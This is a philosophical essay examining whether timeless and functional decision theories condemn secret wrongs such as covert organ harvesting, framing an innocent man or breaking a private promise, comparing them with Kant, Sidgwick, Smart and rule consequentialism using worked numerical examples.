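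The defenders can appeal to an intuition of their own, about Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the driver has brought him to town, the hitchhiker is safe whether or not he pays. On both CDT and EDT he should keep his money, but many people think he should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where most people would take both. They doubt that intuitions can settle much if they change with how a problem is described, and they suggest that the hitchhiker's case has moral overtones because he would be betraying someone who saved his life. On that explanation, the case also gives less support to the surgeon's refusal, since she has made no promise to anyone in the readable country.

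The favourite argument of FDT's defenders is that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom you compare. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but those who would refuse do better if you also count how often people face blackmailers. The surgeons' results also depend on the comparison. In the opaque country, surgeons who update on the survey save 180 more lives a year than surgeons who don't, but they save 300 fewer when the results are averaged over both countries and patients can't tell whether the clause applies.

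Some defenders deny that the agent knows which world she is in. According to the Bentham's Bulldog critique, they often say that she might be the predictor's simulation, in which case her choice helps decide whether the real box contains a bomb. The blogger answers that the simulation needn't be conscious, and that a self-interested agent inside one wouldn't care about the person outside. The second answer doesn't apply to a surgeon who cares about everyone equally. But patients who work out roughly what surgeons would do aren't simulating them in enough detail to give the surgeon reason to wonder whether she is in a patient's head.

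The most direct reply to "people who do not exist" is in Dai's post. His agent has preferences about a whole list of possible worlds, and he suggests assuming by default that every mathematically possible structure might physically exist. He adds that we might care directly about what happens in such structures, whether or not they exist. If the readable country is real somewhere, or if the surgeon cares about its patients as though it were, she is weighing the five against other people, as she does whenever she compares policies. This answers the objection for anyone who shares those preferences, but most people who say that every life matters equally probably mean the lives of actual people.

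A surgeon who cares only about actual people can still follow UDT, but she needs another reason to keep using odds she knows are out of date. She can say that the rational act is the one the best policy prescribes, and that the best policy is the one she would have chosen before the survey. Her critics say that the rational act is the one with the best prospects given everything she now knows. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear whether FDT is meant to judge acts, agents or decision procedures, and the surgeon's case shows why that matters. Both sides can accept every figure in the table and agree that the surgeons should have signed the contract. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises, and the same seems true of judgements about the surgeon who has read the survey and still refuses.

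## Which other people's decisions count as the same decision?

The worked example treats fifty opportunities a year as a single decision because it assumes that a country's surgeons all reason identically. Real surgeons reason differently, and their travellers differ too, so a surgeon who follows TDT needs some way to tell which other decisions count as the same as hers. If only today's killing depends on her reasoning, harvesting saves four lives. If other surgeons' killings depend on it too, she has to count the combined effects of all those killings, which can matter even when patients infer nothing.

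### The traveller in the red cap

The reader of *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* who compared TDT to Kant's ethics suspected that they might share a weakness. No two situations are identical, so TDT seems to let a surgeon harvest a traveller's organs if his case has some unique feature. Suppose that today's traveller wears a red baseball cap. If the surgeon's procedure outputs "harvest if he wears a red cap, otherwise refrain", she kills this man and spares nearly everyone else, and patients who worked this out would have little to fear.

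A class of decisions can also be too broad. The same reader gave the example of a violent response to Hitler, which many people think was justified, in a situation that won't recur. If we classify it as violence against leaders we disagree with, the situation recurs all the time and the violence looks terrible. He asked for a rigorous way to sort decisions into classes.

orthonormal answered that two situations belong together if the differences between them don't massively affect the utilities involved. Another reader filled this in. A vagrant whose organs could save 1,000 people would be a relevantly different case, but the colour of his cap and the $1.94 in his left trouser pocket would not.

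In the thread, one reply called orthonormal's answer "somewhat circular", because part of the problem is knowing how similar two situations must be before similar decisions have similar utility. In the worked example, killing the man in the cap is worth +4 lives if no other killing depends on the surgeon's reasoning, and −4 if it is one of fifty and *q* is 0.2. So she can't check whether the cap affects the utilities until she knows which other killings depend on the same reasoning, but she was supposed to learn that from the check.

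If she added the clause about caps only after seeing the traveller's cap, she would have found something equally distinctive about the next traveller. Her real procedure is then to harvest whenever she can describe the traveller in a way that fits only him, which she can always do. Patients who follow her reasoning should fear her as much as if she had never mentioned caps.

The case is different if the surgeons chose the red-cap clause before they met any travellers. If one traveller in fifty wears a red cap, they will kill one person a year, and patients who work out the policy can avoid wearing one. orthonormal's answer doesn't obviously rule this out, though the policy would yield few organs once people understood it.

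### Kant's version of the problem

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant proposed that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle someone acts on. *Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types* discusses Kant's example of a man who makes a lying promise to get cash. If everyone acted on that maxim, nobody would believe such promises, and the lie would stop working.

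*Interpreting the Categorical Imperative*, an essay on Brian Tomasik's website, reads Kant's test as decision theory. On this reading, you should choose the output of your cognitive algorithm that you could will to be the output of every instance of that algorithm. The essay argues that this clarifies which maxim an action is supposed to follow. But it leaves open what counts as another instance, and the case of the man in the red cap raises the same difficulty.

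Scholars of Kant have a similar dispute. Kahn, in *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, argues against John Rawls that Kant's test applies to the particular maxim one person acts on, rather than to an abstract type that many people could share. Kantians have an answer to the red cap that orthonormal can't use. The lying-promise maxim consists of an act and its purpose. The surgeon's purpose is to save five patients, and the cap doesn't help with that, so a Kantian can leave the cap out of her maxim without first calculating any consequences.

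The likeness between Kant and TDT doesn't go much further. Kant's test is whether everyone could act on the maxim, whereas a surgeon who follows TDT considers only people whose decisions are linked to hers, and she compares results. Kant also required people to treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, which seems to forbid taking the traveller's organs however many lives that would save. Some readers of Kant treat the two requirements as one test in different words, but Timmons points out that being universalisable and respecting humanity are different properties.

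One of orthonormal's readers thought that TDT was already Kantian rather than consequentialist, since an "acausal consequence" sounds like a contradiction. Another replied that agents following TDT still aim for the best state of the world and don't cooperate just because cooperating is nice. The second reader seems right about the aim, but the first is right that the surgeon counts outcomes she doesn't cause.

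### Generalised act consequentialism

Consequentialists have long had their own form of Kant's question, "What if everyone did that?" The philosopher Marcus Singer turned it into the argument that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* distinguishes this from the weaker principle that what is right for one person is right for any similar person in similar circumstances. An ordinary act consequentialist can accept the weaker principle and still harvest the organs, as long as she agrees that any surgeon in her position should too. But she has no reason to accept Singer's argument, because her killing doesn't cause anyone else to kill.

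Greene and Levinstein's own theory, generalised act consequentialism, keeps the act consequentialist's account of what is good but calculates expected utility with FDT instead of CDT. They don't discuss the transplant case, but under their theory the surgeon would ask what would happen if her decision procedure, and every procedure sufficiently like it, returned "harvest".

A parameter called *sim* determines which procedures are similar enough to count as making the same decision. Any useful setting lies between two extremes. At one extreme, *sim* covers only exact copies of the agent's own procedure, so a surgeon with no exact copy decides for herself alone. At the other, it covers every decision procedure anywhere, on the ground that all of them are mathematically related if described abstractly enough. The surgeon's refusal would then count as the same decision as a greengrocer's choice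 of opening hours.

They illustrate the theory with a boycott. Jimmy enjoys DB Cola, whose maker, LexCorp, also runs a mine that is poisoning people who live nearby. LexCorp will close the mine only if enough people stop buying the cola to make mining unprofitable. Mining slightly less wouldn't help, because the mine's presence is what makes people sick.

Jimmy's one can will almost certainly make no difference, so on CDT he should buy it. On generalised act consequentialism, he asks what would happen if everyone who reasons like him refrained. Together they would have a good enough chance of closing the mine, so he should not buy it.

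In a footnote, Greene and Levinstein consider a narrow setting of *sim*, on which hardly anyone counts as similar to Jimmy. He should then buy the cola, because the few people whose decisions are linked to his couldn't close the mine. They accept this and say that a consequentialist has to resist moral indignation if an act has no bad consequences even when generalised. By the same reasoning, a surgeon whose conclusions nobody shares should harvest the organs.

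### Ninety per cent of everyone

Rule consequentialism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences, is the better-known way to take "what if everyone did that?" seriously. In Brad Hooker's influential version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation (Hooker says 90%) internalised it.

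Hooker can't use 100%, because a code for a world in which everyone has internalised it needs no rules about deterring and punishing offenders. Teaching those rules would take effort and bring no benefit, so the best code would leave them out. But this doesn't explain why he chose 90% rather than 80% or 95%. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* quotes Michael Ridge's remark that the figure seems "pulled out of thin air", and Hooker wrote that he was worried about what exactly counts as an overwhelming majority.

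Others have tried to avoid choosing an arbitrary level of acceptance. Ridge averages a code's value over every level. Holly Smith judges a code at the level where it does best. Dale Miller instead asks which code it would be best to teach. Greene and Levinstein think these changes take the theory further from the original question, "what if everyone did that?", because someone who asks a litterer this isn't asking about the next generation's upbringing.

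They also object that codes are slow to change. On a beach with few visitors, it does no harm to teach people that they may each take a pebble home. If crowds unexpectedly arrive two generations later, people raised on that rule will strip the beach. A more complicated rule could allow for crowds, but it would be harder to teach. A generalised act consequentialist decides whether to take a pebble based on her current beliefs about the number of visitors.

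On Hooker's theory, the surgeon imagines a society in which nearly everyone, including her patients, has grown up accepting that surgeons may kill for organs. On generalised act consequentialism, she imagines only that people who reason like her reach a different answer. Her patients stay as they are, except for any change in what they would then infer.

*Sim* is probably no less arbitrary than 90%. Greene and Levinstein defend it by pointing out that "everyone" is ambiguous in ordinary speech. When Molly wonders what would happen if everyone stayed home on election day, she may mean her candidate's supporters or all voters, and *sim* can be set for either. They add that ethicists can choose "the level of generalization that matches our moral convictions".

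That is reasonable if you already have a view about voting and want a theory that fits it. But the surgeon wants to find out whether she may kill someone. If she sets *sim* to fit her conviction that she may not, she learns nothing from the theory's verdict, and a colleague with the opposite conviction can set *sim* to get the opposite verdict.

### A thousand killings and three exposures

The setting matters most when harm begins only after enough people have acted, as with LexCorp's mine. Surgeons can be in that position even if no patient can predict anyone. Suppose that *q* is zero, so that patients learn about harvesting only from killings that come to light. Over twenty years, the surgeons have 1,000 opportunities, and if they take them all, they save a net 4,000 lives. Each killing has a 0.1% chance of exposure, independently of the rest. The public puts one or two exposures down to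 rogue doctors. A third reveals a practice, and 100,000 people then die from avoiding hospitals. (These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.)

On average, one of the 1,000 killings comes to light. The chance of no exposures is about 37%, of exactly one also about 37%, and of exactly two about 18%. That leaves about an 8% chance of three or more, and 8% of 100,000 lives is an expected loss of 8,000. Harvesting at every opportunity therefore loses about 4,000 more lives than it saves, even though each killing is very likely to stay secret.

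A surgeon who follows CDT and thinks that nobody else harvests sees none of this. Her one killing can lead to at most one exposure, which the public will shrug off, so she counts four lives gained and no further harm. If every surgeon thinks the same way, they will all harvest and together run the 8% risk that none of them took into account.

She would expect her own harvesting to do more harm than good if she believed that the others were harvesting at all 999 remaining opportunities. There would then be an 18% chance that exactly two of their killings come to light, and a 0.1% chance that hers comes to light as the third. Multiplying these chances by 100,000 deaths gives about 18 expected deaths, far more than the four lives she would save. So on CDT her verdict depends on what she expects other surgeons to do, while on generalised act consequentialism it depends on how many of them decide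 as she does.

This difference comes from the threshold. Suppose instead that every exposure led to 8,000 deaths. The expected loss from 1,000 killings would again be 8,000 lives, or eight per killing. Eight is more than four, so CDT would be enough to make a surgeon deciding alone refrain. With a threshold, the first two exposures cause no loss, and a surgeon who considers only her own killing never counts a third.

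The result is sensitive to *sim*. In this table, the surgeon's procedure determines what happens at some of the 1,000 opportunities, and surgeons who follow other procedures refrain at the rest.

| Opportunities that her procedure settles | Lives saved by harvesting | Chance of three or more exposures | Expected deaths from avoiding hospitals | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
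| 100 | 400 | 0.015% | 15 | +385 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 1.4% | about 1,430 | about +570 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 8% | about 8,000 | about −4,000 |

Harvesting has the better outcome until the surgeon's decision procedure governs just over 600 opportunities to harvest. A surgeon who thinks half her profession reasons as she does should harvest, while one who thinks three-quarters do should refrain, even though they agree on every fact about exposure and death.

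The verdict depends less on the size of the group when the fear comes from what patients infer. In the worked example with *q* at 0.2, harvesting saves 200 lives a year, but fear causes 400 deaths. If only half the surgeons share a procedure, they save half as many lives, and if patients' expectations also shift by half as much, the deaths from fear halve too, so refraining is still better. A very small group might escape notice, but otherwise the verdict doesn't depend on the exact value of *sim*.

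The surgeons also have more than two options. Greene and Levinstein describe Umberto, who is deciding whether to have children and believes that catastrophe will follow if more than a third of the people like him do. Under the theory, only the third who want children most should have them, and Umberto has to work out whether he is among them.

Surgeons could ration killings in much the same way. If they harvested at only 334 of the 1,000 opportunities, they would save 1,336 lives and lose about 480 in expectation, a net gain of roughly 850. Red caps would now be useful, because if a third of travellers wore them, the surgeons could limit the killings without communicating by harvesting only from those travellers. At about that number, a surgeon who followed CDT and somehow knew what the others were doing would also see no gain in one more killing. The exposure argument therefore supports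 harvesting less often, and it supports never harvesting only if the surgeons must choose between always and never.

The critic can also assume that the chance of exposure is zero, so that three exposures can't happen however many killings there are. Even halving the chance for each killing to 0.05% would be enough. Over 1,000 killings, the risk of three exposures would fall to about 1.4%, and harvesting at every opportunity would save about 2,600 more lives than it loses. The surgeon's only remaining reason to refrain would then be what patients can infer, so she needs to know whether their reasoning is linked to hers at all.

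### Two calculators, and a patient's idea of a doctor

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that no fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the second machine works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If it means "positive" there, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside either machine determines which description is correct.

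If so, there may also be no fact about whether a predictor has run your decision procedure. Interpreting physical processes generously causes another problem, because one process can then count as running many algorithms at once. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match your procedure step for step. Supposing that you decide differently would then mean supposing that the economy is different too.

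A commenter replied that the two calculators are obviously isomorphic (each state of one corresponds to a state of the other), and that this is all FDT needs. If your copy speaks French, you should consider what happens when you say "two-box" and it says *deux boîtes*. You and the copy also differ in weight and power consumption, but a prediction about boxes doesn't depend on these differences.

This fits the role Yudkowsky gave the extra node. Someone who doesn't know 678 × 987 can learn it from either of MacAskill's calculators, if she knows how the foreign one uses its minus sign.

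Bentham's Bulldog raised a harder version of the objection in 2026. Exact copies are rare, so suppose that your brother reasons somewhat like you. If your procedure had returned a different answer, would his have too? You can estimate how likely he is to agree with you, but that is a statistical correlation, and if FDT relied on those, it would recommend the vitamins, as EDT does. The blogger sees no other measure of similarity that FDT could use, and concludes that it gives no verdict in almost all real cases.

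Schwarz raises a related problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Supposing that a procedure returned a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a falsehood. By that reasoning, if FDT had recommended taking both boxes, one of them would have contained a round square.

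He also asks whether, when we suppose that FDT had returned a different answer to one problem, we should hold fixed its answers to others. In the red cap example, suppose the surgeon's procedure had returned "harvest" for the man in the cap. If it would still have returned "refrain" for a bareheaded traveller, patients without caps are safe. If it wouldn't, she may have to spare the man in the cap because of the benefits of sparing somebody else.

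Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on MacAskill's draft, agrees that it is seriously difficult to say what would have happened if a procedure had returned something else, and that a satisfactory account must not let one process run every algorithm at once. But he points to simple formal models in which an agent's possibilities are well defined because they come from what it can prove. He also suggests treating these suppositions as subjective, as many statisticians treat probabilities. On that view, the surgeon uses her best judgement of how other people's conclusions would vary with hers, and doesn't need to discover a hidden fact about whether their decisions are the same. A colleague who judges differently may reach a different verdict without either of them being mistaken.

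A case from MacAskill suggests that a patient with only a rough idea of doctors isn't running the surgeon's procedure. In it, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor knows only your nationality. The predictor isn't running anything like your algorithm, so under FDT it seems you should take both boxes. Several commenters thought this was correct, since a Scot who took both would still find the money the predictor had put there for Scots. A patient who knows only that the woman in front of him is a surgeon seems very similar to this predictor.

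Demski thought that the link might be partial. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale is connected with why you take both boxes. If you had taken only one, perhaps those 10% would have too, and the predictor's view of Scots would have been slightly different. A patient's idea of surgeons may work this way. It comes partly from surgeons and partly from films, and only the part from surgeons could have been different if their reasoning had led to a different conclusion.

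MacAskill doubts that FDT can handle such mixtures, because there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. If we gradually changed the first into the second, FDT's advice would at some point jump from taking both boxes to taking one. Commenters replied that such jumps are normal. If one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, at some point one more penny is enough reason to switch to the other hotel.

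That works if the link gets gradually stronger, as *q* does, but not if two processes either run the same algorithm or don't. A patient with a rough idea of doctors almost certainly isn't running the surgeon's procedure in the strict sense, because he has never considered most of its steps. The surgeon has a reason to spare the traveller for the patient's sake only if partial links count.

Other surgeons are a clearer case. Surgeons who trained at the same school and learned the same arguments may well reason through the same steps in the same order, and the surgeon can ask her colleagues how they reason about less alarming cases. But when exposure is impossible and patients infer nothing, the number of colleagues who decide as she does makes no difference, because each additional killing saves four more lives.

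## Do other secret wrongs come out the same way?

Philosophers and LessWrong users have discussed other secret wrongs that nobody will discover or punish. To see whether TDT treats them like the surgeon's killing, we can ask who would have to infer the decision, whether they act before or after it, and what they would withhold if they expected the wrong to be committed. In the transplant case, patients can stay away from hospitals before or after any killing. The answers in the other cases are quite different, and in one of them the reason to behave well doesn't depend on anyone inferring anything.

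### A debt nobody can collect

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert has to promise a driver $1,000 for a ride to the city, payable on arrival. Being left behind would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver can't make him pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

The driver decides before the hitchhiker does, and she can refuse him the lift. If he would really pay as promised, his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If he would keep the money, she leaves him behind 99 times in 100, and his expected loss is $990,000. With these stakes, if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, he does better as someone who pays.

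The hitchhiker's refusal to pay wouldn't be secret, because the driver would notice at once. But she can't take back the lift, so her finding out doesn't hurt him. The verdict depends only on what she could tell in the desert about whether he would pay. If she had picked up passengers by tossing a coin, his chance of rescue would have been the same whether or not he would pay, and a hitchhiker who followed TDT would keep his $1,000.

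Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, argued on LessWrong that it isn't enough to have cultivated the right disposition beforehand. Unless the disposition takes the later choice away from you, he wrote, you still need a reason to act on it when the time comes. Under TDT, the hitchhiker should pay even once he is safe, because if his reasoning ended in "keep the money", the driver would probably have left him in the desert. He knows that she didn't, but her decision depended on how he would decide, so he can't hold it fixed while he considers refusing. The surgeons' survey was different, because what they learned from it about their country didn't depend on what they would do next.

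*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post, suggests that situations like this shaped human morality. According to the post, our ancestors survived partly by recognising that an act can serve your interests even when it can no longer benefit you, and we experience such acts as things we should do. That might explain why paying the driver feels like a duty. But selection would have favoured a convincing liar even more, so the explanation works only if drivers stayed good at spotting liars.

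### A promise to a dying friend

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, imagines promising a dying friend on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, Smart decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't weaken people's faith in promises, and he concludes that he ought to give the hospital the money. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), his book with Bernard Williams, the fortune is a hoard of gold and the hospital needs a new X-ray machine. He asks whether anyone could deny that he had done right without being open to a charge of heartlessness.

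Only the friend could have inferred the breach in time to act on it, and only while he was alive. In the 1956 version, he couldn't have done much even then, because Smart already controlled the fortune. He might have died less peacefully, which a utilitarian should count, but the hospital would still have got the money.

Suppose instead that the friend has buried the gold and will tell only someone he trusts where it is. He is now in the driver's position. If he expects betrayal, he can die without telling anyone, and neither the hospital nor the jockey club will get anything.

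Even so, TDT doesn't automatically favour keeping the promise. Say that the gold would do ten units of good at the hospital and one at the jockey club. If the friend judges people correctly 90 times in 100, a survivor who would keep the promise does an expected 0.9 units of good, and one who would break it does 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. Breaking it is slightly better, because the hospital makes such good use of the gold on the rare occasions when the friend is fooled. The friend has to be right more than about 91 times in 100 before keeping the promise does more good. (A survivor could also try persuading him to choose the hospital, which would avoid the problem.)

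Smart's defence of secrecy is also odd because he published it. Anyone stranded with a utilitarian could have read the article and hidden the gold. But Smart admits in the same article that he is "pretty sure" he would keep the promise, because he habitually keeps promises and lying about it would go against his nature. A friend who knew him well would therefore be right to trust him, even though someone who knew only his theory would expect betrayal.

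Smart also explains why the objection "suppose everyone did the same" doesn't trouble him. Following A. K. Stout, he distinguishes two versions of it. In the causal version, my act is bad because it will lead other people to do the same. In the hypothetical version, it is bad because the results would be bad if everyone did it, whether or not anyone else will. Smart accepts only the causal version, which doesn't count against breaking a secret promise because nobody else will learn of the breach and copy it. TDT fits neither version. A survivor who follows it considers what his friend would have inferred, even though the breach didn't cause the inference. He considers universal promise-breaking only if other people's decisions are actually linked to his.

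### The clients who never get tested

In the thread under *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a social worker won't warn a friend about a client's HIV status. A much larger group of people might infer his decision. Clients decide whether to be tested before he knows anything about them. If they expect him to disclose their status, they withhold the information he would need to give a warning.

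These clients behave more reasonably than the patients in the worked example, for whom avoiding hospitals is more dangerous than the surgeons are. Someone who fears that a test result will reach his friends can prevent this completely by not taking the test. He may lose the chance of treatment, which could leave him worse off overall, but he can make that choice without misjudging the odds.

The reader who told the story didn't say how many people would avoid testing, so these figures are invented. Suppose discreet warnings in a city would prevent three infections a year, but twelve more would occur if all clients expected warnings, because some people would go untested. Social workers should then stay silent if a policy of warning would raise the chance that clients expect warnings by more than 25 percentage points. Clients may well be that perceptive about a profession with a published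 code, especially in a small community where people share their experiences.

A warning is also harder to hide than a killing, because the social worker has to tell his friend something, and the friend may tell others or confront the client. The social worker has to consider that risk under both CDT and TDT. Under TDT, he also has to consider people who never hear of a leak but can work out what social workers do when they see a friend in danger.

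One social worker who secretly departs from the code is in the same position as the lone surgeon. Clients trust him because they trust his profession, and they will get tested whatever he privately thinks. If word of his warning couldn't spread beyond the friend, he would have no reason under TDT to let the friend take the risk. The argument supports a code of silence for the profession much better than it supports one social worker's silence in a single case.

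### A verdict the mob has to believe

In 1957, H. J. McCloskey asked what a utilitarian should say about a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. As *Utilitarianism For and Against* explains, utilitarians usually reply that the truth might come out, and that the resulting loss of respect for the law would be worse than hundreds of deaths. McCloskey answered that the sheriff could have first-rate evidence that nobody will find out. Smart concedes that the sheriff must then frame the man, though he objects to McCloskey calling him "happy" to accept this.

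The sheriff's evidence covers only this frame-up. The townspeople could still work out what he would do when a riot threatened, and refuse to testify or hide suspects from him. They could also stop believing his verdicts, which would undermine the frame-up. A traveller's organs work whatever anyone believes about the surgeon, but a frame-up is supposed to calm a mob by convincing it that the culprit is dead. If a mob knew that the sheriff found the real culprit half the time and framed somebody the other half, it would think any man he convicted was as likely to be innocent as guilty, and might riot anyway.

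Some mobs may not care who dies as long as somebody does, so a frame-up would satisfy them even if they saw through it. But they would learn that threatening a riot gets them an execution, and they might threaten riots more often. The sheriff would then be like the blackmail victim who attracts blackmailers because they can predict she will pay.

However, framing saves far more lives per victim than harvesting does. If a riot would kill 300 people, framing one man saves a net 299 lives, compared with four for each traveller. Suppose there is one such threat a year, framing always works, and *q* is 0.2. A sheriff who followed TDT should then refuse only if the loss of trust, were everyone to expect frame-ups, would kill more than about 1,500 people a year. That seems unlikely in one small town. The sheriff may have to count every town whose sheriff reasons as he does, but that would also increase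 the number of lives saved from riots.

McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argues that utilitarianism supports unjust punishments whether it is applied to acts or to rules. This is a problem for TDT too. If a town knew and accepted that its sheriff framed people, their inferences about what he does would cause no harm, and TDT would imply that he should continue.

Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, responds that McCloskey's examples are often fanciful and lose much of their force as a result. A defender of TDT can say that it is fanciful to assume the sheriff's character would stay hidden. He might well be able to hide one frame-up, but hiding what kind of man he is from his neighbours would be harder. Smart himself thinks we would probably dislike and fear anyone who could bring himself to frame the innocent man. But that fear counts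 against framing only if people can recognise such a man without having seen him do it.

### Partners who think alike

In all these cases, somebody has to form a correct expectation about the person who might do wrong. Drescher's argument against cheating a business partner doesn't need this. It relies on subjunctive reciprocity, his rule in *Good and Real* that you should do what you would wish everyone in a similar situation to do. As a reader of orthonormal's post summarised it, you shouldn't cheat your partner even if you could certainly get away with it, because if you concluded that cheating was best, your partner would be more likely to conclude that it was best to cheat you.

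Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, illustrates the reasoning with a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get $99 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. Both players are good enough at such problems to find the right answer. If I work out that the right answer is to defect, I should expect the other player to reach the same answer, just as I would expect someone good at sums to get my total, which would leave us with $1 each. So I should cooperate, although nothing I do can affect the other player's move.

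Honesty can pay more than cheating even if the link between the players is very weak. Let *c* be the probability that my partner is honest if I am honest, and *d* the probability that he is honest if I cheat. Honesty is worth 99*c* dollars to me, and cheating is worth 100*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 99*d* dollars. So honesty pays more if *c* − *d* is more than 1/99, or just over one percentage point.

A careful cheat might plan to be honest except when nobody could catch him. According to the same reader, Drescher replies that the partner's honesty would then also depend on the partner's risk of exposure, which the cheat wouldn't want. Suppose two partners play this game once a month and can check on each other in eleven months of the year. If both are always honest, each earns 12 × $99 = $1,188. If both cheat in the unobserved month, each earns 11 × $99 + $1 = $1,090. Cheating in that month would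 earn one partner an extra dollar if the other stayed honest, but when both cheat, each ends up with $98 less.

The partner only has to face the same temptation as I do and think about it in the same way. He doesn't have to predict anything, wonder whether I am honest, or ever discover what I did. The hitchhiker's driver, by contrast, has to be able to read him, but she can otherwise be completely unlike him. Drescher's reason for honesty therefore still applies when nobody can read the cheat, although the hitchhiker loses his reason for paying if the driver can't read him.

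Drescher also thinks that the person you help and the person who helps you can be different people, who never learn what you did. In his view, you should cooperate even if you already know that your benefactor has cooperated, for the same reason that Drescher would take only one box when both boxes are transparent and full.

Similarity doesn't protect the traveller. If the surgeon harvests, surgeons who think like her will harvest too, but she has no reason to wish they wouldn't, because each of them saves a net four lives as long as nobody infers or discovers it. A cheat does have a reason to wish that people who think like him wouldn't cheat, since they take his money.

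Real partners are less alike than Drescher's players. In the talk, he acknowledged that his argument assumes everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is. He hoped that a weaker link between people of limited rationality would still justify cooperation, but he knew of no satisfactory treatment of the question. Drescher also worried that TDT might just assume the link between two people's choices without giving a reason to believe in it. He thought this would matter more when the two were only roughly similar. The surgeon had the same difficulty in deciding which colleagues share her decision.

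A worse problem is that someone who applied Drescher's rule strictly would treat a calculating partner better than one who is honest out of habit. If your partner would never cheat you, however you reasoned, then *c* and *d* are both 1, and cheating him in secret earns you an extra dollar.

### Once, and never again

Another reader of orthonormal's post tried to construct a case with every reason for restraint removed. In this case, a group of ethics students secretly kill a healthy man and give his organs to people who need them. He was homeless, had been to prison, and had no family or friends. The people they save are much-loved entrepreneurs and scientists working to prevent ageing. The killing increases total happiness, and the students don't intend to do it again.

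Nobody in this story infers the killing, so nobody can respond by withholding anything. The promise not to repeat it is meant to address the worry about what would happen if such killings were common. But if the students' reasons were good the first time, they will be just as good when the next patients need organs, unless something relevant has changed. Having killed once doesn't make the next killing less useful. Other students with the same reasons would reach the same conclusion, each group meaning to act only once.

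This makes "only once" hard to believe, but it isn't a reason to condemn the killing under TDT. If nobody can infer or discover any of it, more groups of students doing the same would save more people. Repetition is harmful in the story only if it brings exposure or changes what people expect. If people could infer what the students would do, homeless people and others whom nobody would miss would have the most to fear. They might avoid clinics and shelters, and some would die as a result. People with families could carry on as before, so the total harm might be smaller than if surgeons chose travellers at random.

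The reader also asked whether the students should go to jail in a country where Yudkowsky was president and LessWrong users made the laws. Under TDT, they could have done the right thing and still deserve jail. The law is public even if the killing is secret, so if courts let off killers who had been sure that their killing was secret and useful, everyone could infer that, including killers who were wrong about either. Smart says something similar about his broken promise. If somebody found a note about it in a bottle washed ashore, it would be rational to condemn him, even though he had been right to give the money to the hospital.

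The table assumes that when people infer the decision, they withhold enough to outweigh the gain from the wrong. The last column assumes that they infer nothing and that no leak does the same damage.

| Case | Who would have to infer it | TDT's verdict if they can | TDT's verdict if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret organ harvesting | Patients | Refrain | Harvest |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The driver | Pay | Keep the money |
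| Desert-island promise | The dying friend | Keep the promise | Give the money to the hospital |
| Client's HIV status | People deciding whether to be tested | Stay silent | Warn the friend |
| Sheriff and the riot | Townspeople, including the mob | Don't frame the man | Frame him |
| Cheating a business partner | Nobody, if the partner thinks alike | Don't cheat | Don't cheat, unless the partner would be honest regardless |
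| Ethics students' one killing | People whom nobody would miss | Refrain | Kill |

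## How do consequentialists answer without timeless decision theory?

Consequentialists were arguing about secret wrongs long before anyone proposed TDT. Most counted only what an act causes. If patients had already reasoned their way to fearing the surgeon, killing the traveller wouldn't cause that fear, so it gave her no reason to spare him. Some accept that she should kill him but add that nobody should say so in public. Others say she should follow a firm rule against killing, or choose as if her patients knew how she chooses.

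### A doctrine to keep quiet

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, asks when a utilitarian may break a rule that he wants nearly everyone else to keep. He notes that an army marching over a bridge might make it collapse, but nobody objects to one traveller crossing. For a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be the worst conceivable crime, yet people may choose celibacy because there is no danger that too many others will do the same.

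He thinks lying is different from celibacy. Most people would still want children if everyone agreed that celibacy was permissible. But their reluctance to lie depends on believing lying is wrong, and it would fade if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like. In a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could excuse a lie by relying on other people's honesty, because they would have no reason to think that others in their position would act differently.

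This resembles Drescher's argument against cheating a partner who thinks as you do, but Sidgwick needs only a prediction about how others behave. If others are already lying, one more lie may do real damage, just as one more traveller matters on a bridge that an army is crossing. In the example where a third exposure emptied the hospitals, a surgeon who followed CDT and expected all her colleagues to harvest refrained for the same reason.

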